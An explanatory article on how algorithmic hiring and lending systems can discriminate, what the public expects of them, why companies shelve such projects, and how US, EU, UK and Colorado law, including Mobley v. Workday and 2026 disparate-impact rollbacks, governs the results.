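# Fairness requirements for algorithmic decision systems, and why companies shelve projects that fail them

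## What algorithmic decision systems do and what people expect of them

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes, or materially influences, decisions about people. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, banks to decide on loans, insurers to set premiums, landlords to screen tenants, and public agencies to assess benefit claims. Some apply rules that people wrote. Others use machine learning, a statistical method that derives the rules from records of earlier cases, and most of the dispute over fairness is about these. Algorithmic decision systems are expected, both by the public and under the law, to treat groups of people fairly. Companies have dropped some systems that failed to do so, most famously Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, and have kept others running.

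### How a hiring score comes about

Suppose a company that runs call centres receives 2,000 applications a month and has enough recruiters to read 400 of them. It has files on 5,000 past applicants, including what happened to each. Its engineers, or a vendor it pays, must first choose something in those files for the software to predict, called the target. The files don't record whether a person would be good at the job, so the team picks something they do record, such as whether a recruiter invited the person to an interview or whether the person, once hired, stayed for twelve months.

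A training procedure then searches the old files for features that were associated with the target, such as years of experience, words in the résumé or distance from the office, and gives each a weight. In the simplest models, the software adds up the weights for a new applicant and turns the sum into a score. A score of 0.63 means that about 63 in 100 past applicants with similar files met the target.

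A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a cut-off. Here the company might set it to keep 400 applications. It would then reject the applicant ranked 401st, although her score differs from the 400th applicant's only in the third decimal place. The number of recruiters determines this cut-off, regardless of who could do the work.

Companies use these scores differently. In some, a recruiter reads every file with the score beside it. In others, the software rejects everyone below a cutoff and the recruiter reads only the rest. She can then catch a score that is too high, but not one that is too low, because she never sees those files. In a survey reported in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. The managers were describing software they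 may not know well, so the figure suggests that the practice is common but is not a reliable measure of how common.

### Where unfairness enters

An algorithmic system can be prejudiced without its engineers intending it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* quotes an AI researcher who rejected the idea of "a malicious computer scientist" building prejudice into a model on purpose, and instead blamed ignorance of what is in the data.

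Past decisions are the most obvious source. If the target is "a recruiter invited this person", the software reproduces the recruiters' habits, including any they would not openly defend. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that if software is asked to find résumés that look like those of current staff, "reproducing the demographics of the existing workforce is virtually guaranteed". To avoid this, a company can try to predict performance after hiring, which no recruiter decided. But it has performance records only for the people its recruiters hired, so it doesn't know how the others would have done.

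The target itself can also be wrong, even when it looks neutral, as "stayed twelve months" does. If women left the call centre more often because the night shifts clashed with childcare, or because of one bad manager, the software will mark women down for the company's failings. Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed research and industry literature on why organisations give up AI projects in *To Build or Not to Build?*, and they list an unmeasurable target among the recurring problems. Teams then use a measurable stand-in, and the difference between the stand-in and the real target becomes an error in the system. They add that a fairness test late in the project may miss a fault that entered when the team framed the problem. The test usually takes the target as the truth, so software that predicts "stayed twelve months" perfectly will pass.

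Deleting the column for sex or race from the files helps less than one would hope, because other data can serve as proxies, or stand-ins, for protected traits, which are traits on which the law forbids discrimination. The name of a women's college is a proxy for sex, as is the word "women's" in "women's rugby team". Goodman lists postcodes, languages spoken and membership of a Black student union or a Latino professional association as possible proxies for race. Video interviews add speech patterns and eye contact, which differ between cultures and with some disabilities. Several weak proxies together can identify a group quite well even if none would alone.

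Small groups provide too little data for the procedure to learn from reliably. Say that 40 of the 5,000 old files belong to people who disclosed a disability. If half of them met the target, the margin of error on that share is about 15 percentage points; for a group of 4,000, it would be about 1.5. The weights derived for the 40 are therefore largely noise. Overall accuracy won't reveal the problem, since software that is wrong about all 40 and right about everyone else is still 99.2% accurate.

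### What people mean by "fair"

An engineer who calls the call-centre scorer fair often means that it does not use protected traits. This can be true but give little assurance of fairness when other inputs act as proxies for those traits. A company that holds no data on its applicants' sex or race also cannot easily check how the groups fare.

Critics tend to look at outcomes. Imagine that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that 200 men and 120 women clear the cut-off. That is one in five men but fewer than one in eight women, and many people would call it unfair without hearing more. The company might answer that the applicants differed. Suppose it is right, and 250 of the men and 150 of the women could do the job. If everyone who passed was capable, the software turned away one in five capable applicants of each sex, so its error rates are equal even though its outcomes are not. To equalize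 the outcomes, the company would have to either pass 200 women, at least 50 of whom could not do the job, or pass only 120 men and turn away more than half of the capable ones. Statisticians have formal measures for both outcomes and error rates. The dispute is about which matters, and it depends heavily on whether the count of capable applicants can be trusted. If that count comes from the old recruiters' judgments, equal error rates may only mean that the software reproduces their bias equally accurately for men and women.

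A rejected applicant may care about neither comparison. She wants to know why she was rejected and to have someone review the decision if the reason is mistaken. This is procedural fairness, and a system can lack it even if every decision it makes is correct.

A decision system can treat groups equally and still not work. Software that scored applicants on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in their video, might reject men and women at equal rates and with equal errors, but it would still deny people jobs for no good reason. Chappidi and Singh describe a system for predicting criminality that its developers abandoned only after they had built it. They suggest that the people involved may have struggled to see that the problem as designed had no solution. Adjusting the system's results between groups would not have fixed this.

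### What the public expects

In a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, 91% said that AI systems must treat people fairly, as TechRound reported. Few people would say otherwise, so questions about trade-offs are more informative. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports the institute's polling of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025, in which 89% agreed that companies should hold AI products back until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters agreed with restricting or banning some uses on ethical or social grounds even at an economic cost, and only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. These results suggest that most of the UK public would, at least in principle, support a company that shelves a doubtful system.

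In hiring, Americans object most to AI making the final decision. Pew polled around 11,000 US adults, and Tech Brew's *Survey finds most Americans say no to use of AI in hiring* (2023) reports that more than 70% opposed this use and around two-thirds would not want to apply to an employer that used AI this way. Views were more mixed on letting AI review applications, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring*. A scorer that rejects people before a recruiter reads their applications is in effect making the final decision, whatever the company calls it.

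Europeans answered similarly. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports interviews with 26,415 people in the 27 EU member states in April and May 2024. Interviewers asked how positively or negatively people perceived "the use of digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence" for various activities at work. For selecting job applicants, 57% answered negatively and 36% positively; for firing workers automatically, 78% answered negatively. Views on automated selection differed widely between countries, with 67% negative in France and 52% positive in Malta. Across the EU, 74% rated a ban on fully automated decision-making as important.

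The demand for a fair procedure is clearest in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), which surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. It found that 63% were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. When asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, 65% a way to appeal against decisions, and 61% information on how a system had reached a decision about them. The researchers also told respondents that many AI systems aim to be faster and more accurate than a human, but that explaining their decisions may not always be possible. Even so, only 8% put accuracy above explanation, and 62% wanted an explanation with every decision.

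Many people worry about bias in AI, but many also expect AI to discriminate less than humans do. In a Pew Research Center study, 55% of US adults were highly worried about bias in AI, as were 55% of the AI experts surveyed. Yet when the Ada Lovelace Institute gave people a list of possible benefits and drawbacks of AI in lending, 44% selected that it would be less likely than bankers to discriminate, and only 16% that it would be more likely. For welfare claims, the shares were 39% and 14%. Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* reports a similar pattern among Black adults in the US. Most see racial or ethnic bias in hiring as a major problem, and among those who do, one in five thought AI would make it worse, but more thought AI would help.

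Many people therefore seem to distrust automated decisions while suspecting that human ones are more prejudiced. Their other answers suggest why. The most common worry about AI in lending, at 59%, was that it would take less account of individual circumstances than a banker would, and 54% thought it would make decisions hard to understand. If these worries explain the distrust, a company cannot overcome it merely by showing that its software discriminates less than its staff. These answers call for some caution, because only 24% had heard of AI assessing loan applicants before the survey, so most people were judging something they had just learned about.

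Answers also depend on the verb in the question. In August 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) asked US adults whether AI would do better than "people whose job it is" at certain tasks. The share who thought so ranged from 10% for parole decisions to 26% for medical diagnoses, with hiring among the lower-ranking tasks. In the EU survey, 53% agreed that robots and AI *can* be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace. The European Commission's press release, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), overstated this result as majority support for using them to make decisions at work. Many people who agree that software can decide accurately evidently do not want it choosing job applicants, and an employer who cited the release to defend automated hiring would be relying on a question the survey did not ask.

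People are no more confident in the companies and government that would have to fix these problems. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The lack of confidence in government regulation is partly partisan. Since 2024 it has fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans and risen by 20 points to 74% among Democrats.

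### The forms of shelving

Shelving a system can mean cancelling it before release, pausing it, or withdrawing it after release. The call-centre company might turn down the proposal for a résumé scorer and never build one, which Chappidi and Singh call non-development. Or it might start building one, test it on old files, dislike the results and cancel the project. They use "abandonment" for any decision to stop building or using a system, including both that cancellation and a full withdrawal, in which the company permanently stops using the scorer on real applicants.

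A pause differs from abandonment because the company intends to switch the system back on or leaves that possibility open. A pause can also be local. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. A company can also remove one feature and keep the rest, as the interview-software vendor HireVue did when it dropped facial analysis from its screening product. Chappidi and Singh counted neither of these as abandonment. They searched a public repository of AI incidents for words such as "suspension", "pause" and "scrapped", found 143 entries and discarded 52. Some of the discarded entries involved no AI system, and in others the developer had only changed the system or brought it back.

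Of the 91 remaining systems, 77 had already been released when their owners abandoned them. That proportion is weak evidence of how often companies abandon systems before release, because newspapers and incident databases seldom cover rejected proposals. The researchers therefore also asked practitioners, and collected 12 examples of abandoned projects, many of which had ended before release. Several of those practitioners expected their organisations to resume the work if they had more time or staff.

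## Which discrimination law applies, and who answers for the result

A woman rejected by the call-centre company's software could bring a disparate treatment claim, a disparate impact claim, or both. Disparate treatment means the company treated her worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice disadvantaged her group without adequate justification, whatever the company intended.

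An engineer who gives the model a column for sex, or deliberately uses women's colleges as a stand-in for it, exposes the company to a disparate treatment claim. But if the model learns to use the college names during training and nobody notices, a rejected applicant will struggle to prove that anyone acted because of her sex. Most complaints about algorithmic decision systems therefore depend on disparate impact, which the US federal government has been trying to narrow since 2025. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, victims of intentional discrimination can recover compensatory and punitive damages. Someone who proves only disparate impact can get back pay and a court order to change the practice, but not those damages.

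The statute that applies depends on the decision and the trait:

| Decision | Main US federal statute | Impact claims in court |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs (race, colour, religion, sex, national origin) | Title VII | Available since 1971, and part of the statute since 1991 |
| Jobs (age 40 and over) | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Available to employees since 2005; courts disagree about applicants |
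| Jobs (disability) | Americans with Disabilities Act | Available; the statute names tests that screen out disabled people |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed; the Supreme Court has never decided |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Available; the Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015 |
| Programmes that receive federal money | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Private plaintiffs have had to prove intent since 2001 |

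Most insurance pricing falls under state law.

### How a US impact claim works

The disparate-impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school diploma or a pass in a standard intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because Congress had directed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

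Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), turned this into working rules in 1978. Their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures treat any selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. To validate a procedure, the employer must show evidence that it predicts or measures what the job needs. The four-fifths rule also comes from these guidelines.

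The Supreme Court made disparate-impact claims harder to prove in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were non-white and most other staff were white. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough by itself and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. They also had to persuade the court that the employer's business reasons were inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress shifted that burden to the employer but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

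A claim now has three steps. Suppose again that the scorer passes 20% of men and 12% of women. The rejected woman must first show that a particular practice, here the scorer, causes the disparity. She may not have to identify which of its weights cause it, because the 1991 Act lets a court treat a decision process as one practice if she shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. That exception could matter a great deal with machine learning, where even the engineers may not know what each input contributes.

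The company must then prove that the scorer is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress defined neither phrase. The law firm Parsons Behle gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is lawful only if business necessity justifies it. For software that predicts who will stay twelve months, the company would naturally show that people with high scores did stay longer and that turnover costs it money. Software that predicts which applicants a recruiter would invite is harder to defend, because its accuracy shows only that its predictions match recruiters' choices.

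Even if the company proves this, the woman wins if she can point to a less discriminatory alternative that it refuses to adopt. For example, the scorer might work almost as well and pass more women if it ignored the distance from home to office. The parties would then argue about whether that version works well enough.

### The dispute over unintended harm

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as her agency applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, answered on 9 June that they were not. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), starts from the premise that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal outcomes. It argues that nearly every job qualification disadvantages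 one group or another, so an employer who is liable for such disparities will watch the racial results of its hiring and adjust its decisions to improve them. The opinion reasons that because the government could not lawfully make such race-based decisions itself, it cannot pressure private companies into making them.

The office preserved disparate impact but read Title VII narrowly enough to avoid the conflict, so that the doctrine reaches only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It took this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that give rise to a strong inference of intent.

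On this reading, each step of the claim favours the employer more. The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. The employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. An alternative counts only if it is equally effective, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment prevails. The call-centre scorer would very probably survive a challenge, even if it passed far fewer women and a slightly less accurate version would have passed more.

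One of the Office of Legal Counsel's examples is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a claim. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may still consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A company that cancels a scorer after trials on old files is therefore in a safer position than one that discards a ranking of live applicants because of its racial make-up. How much safer is uncertain, because the office regards even neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. If the company can show that the scorer also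 predicted performance badly, it has a reason for cancelling that doesn't involve race.

*Griggs* is the obvious difficulty for the Office of Legal Counsel, since the trial court found no intent to discriminate and the employer still lost. The office replied that there was a serious risk that the employer had intended to discriminate, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the written test on the day Title VII took effect. This may be a fair account of what the company was doing, but the Supreme Court didn't base its ruling on it. The 1991 Act is also a difficulty for the office. Congress required the employer to prove job-relatedness, and a presumption that selection procedures are job-related shifts much of that burden back to the plaintiff. Congress also told courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before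 *Wards Cove*, yet the office cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that cost counts against an alternative. The office has some answer to this, because the Court took that rule from a 1988 plurality opinion.

Supreme Court justices have taken the constitutional worry seriously for years. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the Court would have to confront the conflict sooner or later. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), even the majority that upheld impact claims under the Fair Housing Act warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

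On 17 September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states answered with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which describes disparate impact liability as a "longstanding, constitutional tool" for removing unjustified barriers, whether or not they are intentional. The attorneys general stress that a disparity is not unlawful by itself, since the needs of a particular business or profession may justify it. Their main objection is that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute that Congress passed, or alter state law by memorandum. They also tell companies that collecting data is one way to ensure their practices are fair, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel objects to rules that lead employers to examine hiring results by race. NFHA (2026), a fair-housing coalition that welcomed the guidance, noted that it covers housing,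 lending, education and healthcare as well as jobs.

Both the attorneys general and the Office of Legal Counsel accept that a disparity can help "smoke out" hidden intent, a phrase the Office borrows from Scalia. They disagree about unintended harm, which is the usual kind when software learns from old files. If a résumé scorer reproduces its recruiters' habits without anyone noticing, the states would make the company justify the result, while the federal lawyers would ask little more than whether the scorer had some plausible connection to the job.

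No court has to follow either document. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says the federal opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, and the attorneys general state that their guidance creates no rights beyond existing law. A company can still use the guidance to see who intends to enforce the law. The signatories include the attorneys general of California, New York, Illinois and Washington.

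### What the federal agencies have withdrawn, and what remains

The Justice Department presented its opinion as a way to carry out Executive Order 14281, President Trump's 2025 order against disparate impact liability. The EEOC had acted on that order well before the opinion. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* describes an internal memo in which the EEOC planned to close almost all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by 30 September 2025. Applicants therefore can't expect the EEOC to investigate such a case. They must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but they can sue once it closes the charge. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the opinion does not affect section 703(k), the part of Title VII that contains the three steps, and that private class actions remain as viable as before.

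The EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 selection guidelines in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. Rescission would remove the EEOC's text on the four-fifths rule and on validation. An employer in court would still have to prove that its test was job-related, but would have no official account of what proof is enough. The Office of Legal Counsel had a reasonable complaint about the current account, which lists 34 essential items for documenting a single study of whether scores predict performance. Still, having completed that list gives a company some help in convincing a judge.

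According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the federal employment agencies called disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decision systems, and warned that companies relying on the opinion to use unvalidated tools may face private and state claims. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, labour economists and attorneys similarly advised employers not to take the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their tests.

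Also in October 2026, the EEOC revoked its guidance on using arrest and conviction records in employment decisions, as Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reported. A company whose software rejects people with such records can still face a private disparate-impact claim.

Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 have had to file an annual demographic report, the EEO-1, which counts workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the agency considers the data unnecessary for enforcement and the burden too great. Lucas added that the form may encourage employers to discriminate. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the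 commission, voted against the proposal. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) notes that the EEOC has used the reports to set priorities and inform investigations. Comments were due by 24 August, according to *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), and the requirement ends only if the agency adopts a final rule.

Losing the EEO-1 form would make it harder for outsiders to notice a problem. It would matter less to a company that wants to test its scorer, because the form counts employees, not rejected applicants. Such a company already needs its own records of who applied and what the software did with each applicant.

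The legal basis for disparate impact claims is weaker in lending. According to de Kervor and Levine, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in a second opinion, issued on 12 June 2026, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact liability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation under that statute, had proposed in November 2025 to remove the impact test from the regulation. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the statute allows these claims, so a private borrower who relies on it alone has no precedent comparable to *Griggs*. Mortgage applicants can also use the Fair Housing Act, for which *Inclusive Communities* remains binding.

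The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to delete its own regulation on disparate impact. Courts would then apply the Supreme Court's ruling without the regulation's detailed steps. Lenders and landlords should check whether these changes have taken effect before relying on either regulation. The housing department also tried to attach conditions to the money it gives state and local agencies for enforcing fair housing laws. A coalition of attorneys general sued and obtained relief, as the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Secures Full Victory In Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026) announced on 9 September. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also abandoned disparate impact in August, and that the commission considers such cases beyond its authority.

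State law fills part of the gap, but the rules vary by state. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* counts four states that recently wrote disparate impact into law. New York's standard follows the same three steps as Title VII, according to the National Law Review. New Jersey did not sign the September guidance, but the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) reported that the state's attorney general had already said a company can be liable for using a discriminatory AI tool without meaning to discriminate. Texas's AI statute, by contrast, requires intent, and the National Law Review notes that a disparate impact is not sufficient to show it. A company that uses one scorer to hire in several states has to meet the strictest of these rules or run different versions. Executive Order 14281 also told the U.S. attorney general to consider whether federal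 law overrides state impact laws, which the courts may eventually have to decide.

### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

All these statutes were written for employers, lenders and landlords, but a different company often builds the software. Workday, a California company, sells human-resources software that large employers use to receive and screen job applications. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers that had turned him down. People of Color in Tech (2026) describes him as a Black, disabled man in his forties who said he had applied for over 100 jobs without getting one.

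Workday replied that it was not Mobley's employer, so the statutes did not cover it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for its customers. But Title VII also covers an employer's agents. As Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make it their agent. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and let the impact claims continue.

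Whether the agent theory applies to a vendor depends on what its software does. A vendor has a good argument that the employer made the decision if its program only stores applications or filters them by a rule the employer entered, but a much weaker one if its model recommends whom to reject. Workday maintains that its tools do not make hiring decisions and assess only qualifications. The theory does not release the employer from liability. If the call-centre company bought its scorer, a rejected applicant could sue the company for using it and possibly the vendor as well. The company and the vendor could agree by contract who pays, but that agreement would not bind the applicant.

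In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people in a similar position can opt in to. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and did not get an employment recommendation. Workday had told the court that its customers' systems rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. Judge Lin's order was preliminary. It let the plaintiffs notify potential members but did not find that the software discriminated.

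The age claim faced a further problem because two federal appeals courts, in Chicago and Atlanta, had ruled that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring impact claims. Judge Lin still allowed the applicants' claims in March 2026. She also let the plaintiffs amend some of their disability and state-law claims, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in early July she refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately to the federal appeals court for California, because doing so would not advance the case. Workday can raise the question again after a final judgment, and if it won, the collective action would probably fail. The Justice Department's June opinion does not threaten the age claim, since the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left the age statute aside.

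On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request for the data from Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Other companies will probably route their testing through lawyers too, but a company generally can't keep test results secret and also rely on them in court to show that its product is fair. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but this ruling leaves the plaintiffs unable to check that claim against the data.

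On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin widened the case by rejecting Workday's argument that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside California who applied for jobs elsewhere. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood), she did so because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs, develops and operates the tools at its California headquarters. If that holds, a vendor based in California may be liable under California law for rejections anywhere, even in states whose own law requires intent.

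Judge Lin also let one plaintiff proceed on a disability claim based on proxies. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example of such a proxy. The plaintiff is a cancer survivor with asthma, and HR Dive reports that her new complaint linked her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. An earlier version without those details had failed. Judge Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

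These rulings establish that a vendor can be a defendant, at least in this court and at this stage, but they do not decide whether Workday's software discriminates. According to Claims Journal, experts say there are few similar suits partly because applicants don't know when an employer uses AI, so the small number is weak evidence of how many systems would withstand a legal challenge.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

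The EU's equality directives and Britain's Equality Act 2010 both prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. European law therefore has no equivalent of the American argument over whether unintended harm counts. The EU's rules on race cover housing, education and services as well as work, but its rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only work. The Equality Act covers work, services and housing for most traits.

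Direct discrimination is the counterpart of disparate treatment, but it doesn't require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. Women then reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife of the same age did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council had only wanted to help pensioners, because pension age was itself set by sex. An engineer who uses a perfect proxy in good faith could also commit direct discrimination, which an organisation cannot justify, with few exceptions other than age.

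A company can justify indirect discrimination, but the test is more demanding than the one the US Justice Department proposes. The European Court of Justice set it out in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a department store that excluded part-time workers, mostly women, from its pension scheme. The measure must meet a real business need and be suitable and necessary for meeting it. British law requires "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", and courts weigh the aim's importance against the harm to the group.

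As part of this test of necessity, an employer in Europe has to show that a less discriminatory method would not have been enough, whereas in the US the rejected applicant has to find an alternative and prove that it works. British courts also don't accept saving money as a sufficient reason on its own, while the Office of Legal Counsel would let an employer reject an alternative simply because it costs more. The call-centre company might therefore win in an American court with a scorer slightly more accurate than a fairer version, but lose in a British one, where a judge could find that the extra accuracy did not justify excluding so many women.

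Not knowing why a system disadvantages a group is also less of a defence. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates. Nobody could explain the gap. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants needed to show the disadvantage but not explain it, and that the employer could then try to justify the test.

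A court in Bologna applied similar reasoning to software in December 2020. The delivery company Deliveroo ranked its Italian riders partly by whether they turned up for sessions they had booked, and higher-ranked riders chose their next sessions first. The ranking did not distinguish between riders who stayed away for trivial reasons and those who were ill or on strike. The court found that this discriminated indirectly against riders who took part in union action. Deliveroo had not explained how the system worked in enough detail to rebut the claim. The court ordered the company to pay €50,000 in damages to the unions that had sued, although it had already stopped using the ranking.

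Deliveroo ran its own system, so the case did not test a vendor's liability. The Equality Act makes a British employer liable for discrimination by an agent acting with its authority, and usually makes the agent liable too. A British applicant suing a software supplier on this basis would have to persuade a tribunal that the employer had handed the supplier part of the decision, which is much the same argument as Mobley's.

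## Which rules written for automated decisions apply

Discrimination statutes apply whether a recruiter or a computer chooses people. Several governments have added rules specifically for automated decisions, and these mostly regulate the procedures companies follow when using the software. Of these rules, only Illinois's employment statute and California's civil rights regulations directly prohibit an unfair result. New York City requires employers to test hiring software for bias but sets no passing score. Colorado's new act relies on notices and human review. California's privacy regulations add a written risk assessment, and the EU's AI Act relies mainly on a risk process that the vendor must complete before selling the system. A company can satisfy several of these rules with software that treats women much worse than men, though it would still have to justify that under discrimination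 law.

### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, which would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it before it took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the replacement bill, senators introduced it on 1 May 2026, both chambers passed it by wide margins, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

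The replacement dropped the duty of reasonable care and most of the other requirements that would have made a company look for discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the 2024 act also required annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. The new act requires none of these. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the legislature also removed the separate legal claim for algorithmic discrimination. The state's existing discrimination laws apply to automated decisions instead (DLA Piper, 2026).

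The call-centre company could therefore meet every duty in the new act even if its scorer passed 20% of men and 12% of women and the company had never calculated either figure. A rejected woman could still sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and complying with the new act would not be a defence.

The act does make it easier to sue vendors. Derek Mobley had to argue that Workday was its customers' agent, but under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a developer may be liable in a discrimination case if a customer used the software as the developer intended and its output materially influenced the decision. Courts must divide the fault between the two companies, and a contract generally cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the liability terms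 and wider scope may push companies back towards the governance measures that the legislature deleted. That seems likely for vendors, since one customer's lawsuit could expose a flaw in software that hundreds of others use. It is less clear for deployers, because a plaintiff cannot obtain bad test results from a company that never tests its scorer.

The act covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. It applies to software whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people, even if a person such as a recruiter makes the final decision. A program that only summarises résumés, without scoring, ranking or recommending candidates, is not covered. Many insurers and healthcare organisations are largely exempt, but not when they hire.

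A deployer must tell people before it uses such software, and a prominent link near the application form is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also give them a simple way to ask what the software is called, who developed it and what kinds of personal data it used. They can have wrong facts corrected, but not a score or a prediction. They can also ask for a review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the underlying evidence and "does not default to the system output". The deployer must keep compliance records for three years.

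Human review would probably cost the call-centre company more than the notices. If one in ten of the 1,600 applicants it turns away each month asked for a review, its recruiters would have 160 files to read with some care on top of their usual 400. The act requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the company would surely argue that this much review was not reasonable. If that argument succeeds, the right to review will be worth little in high-volume hiring.

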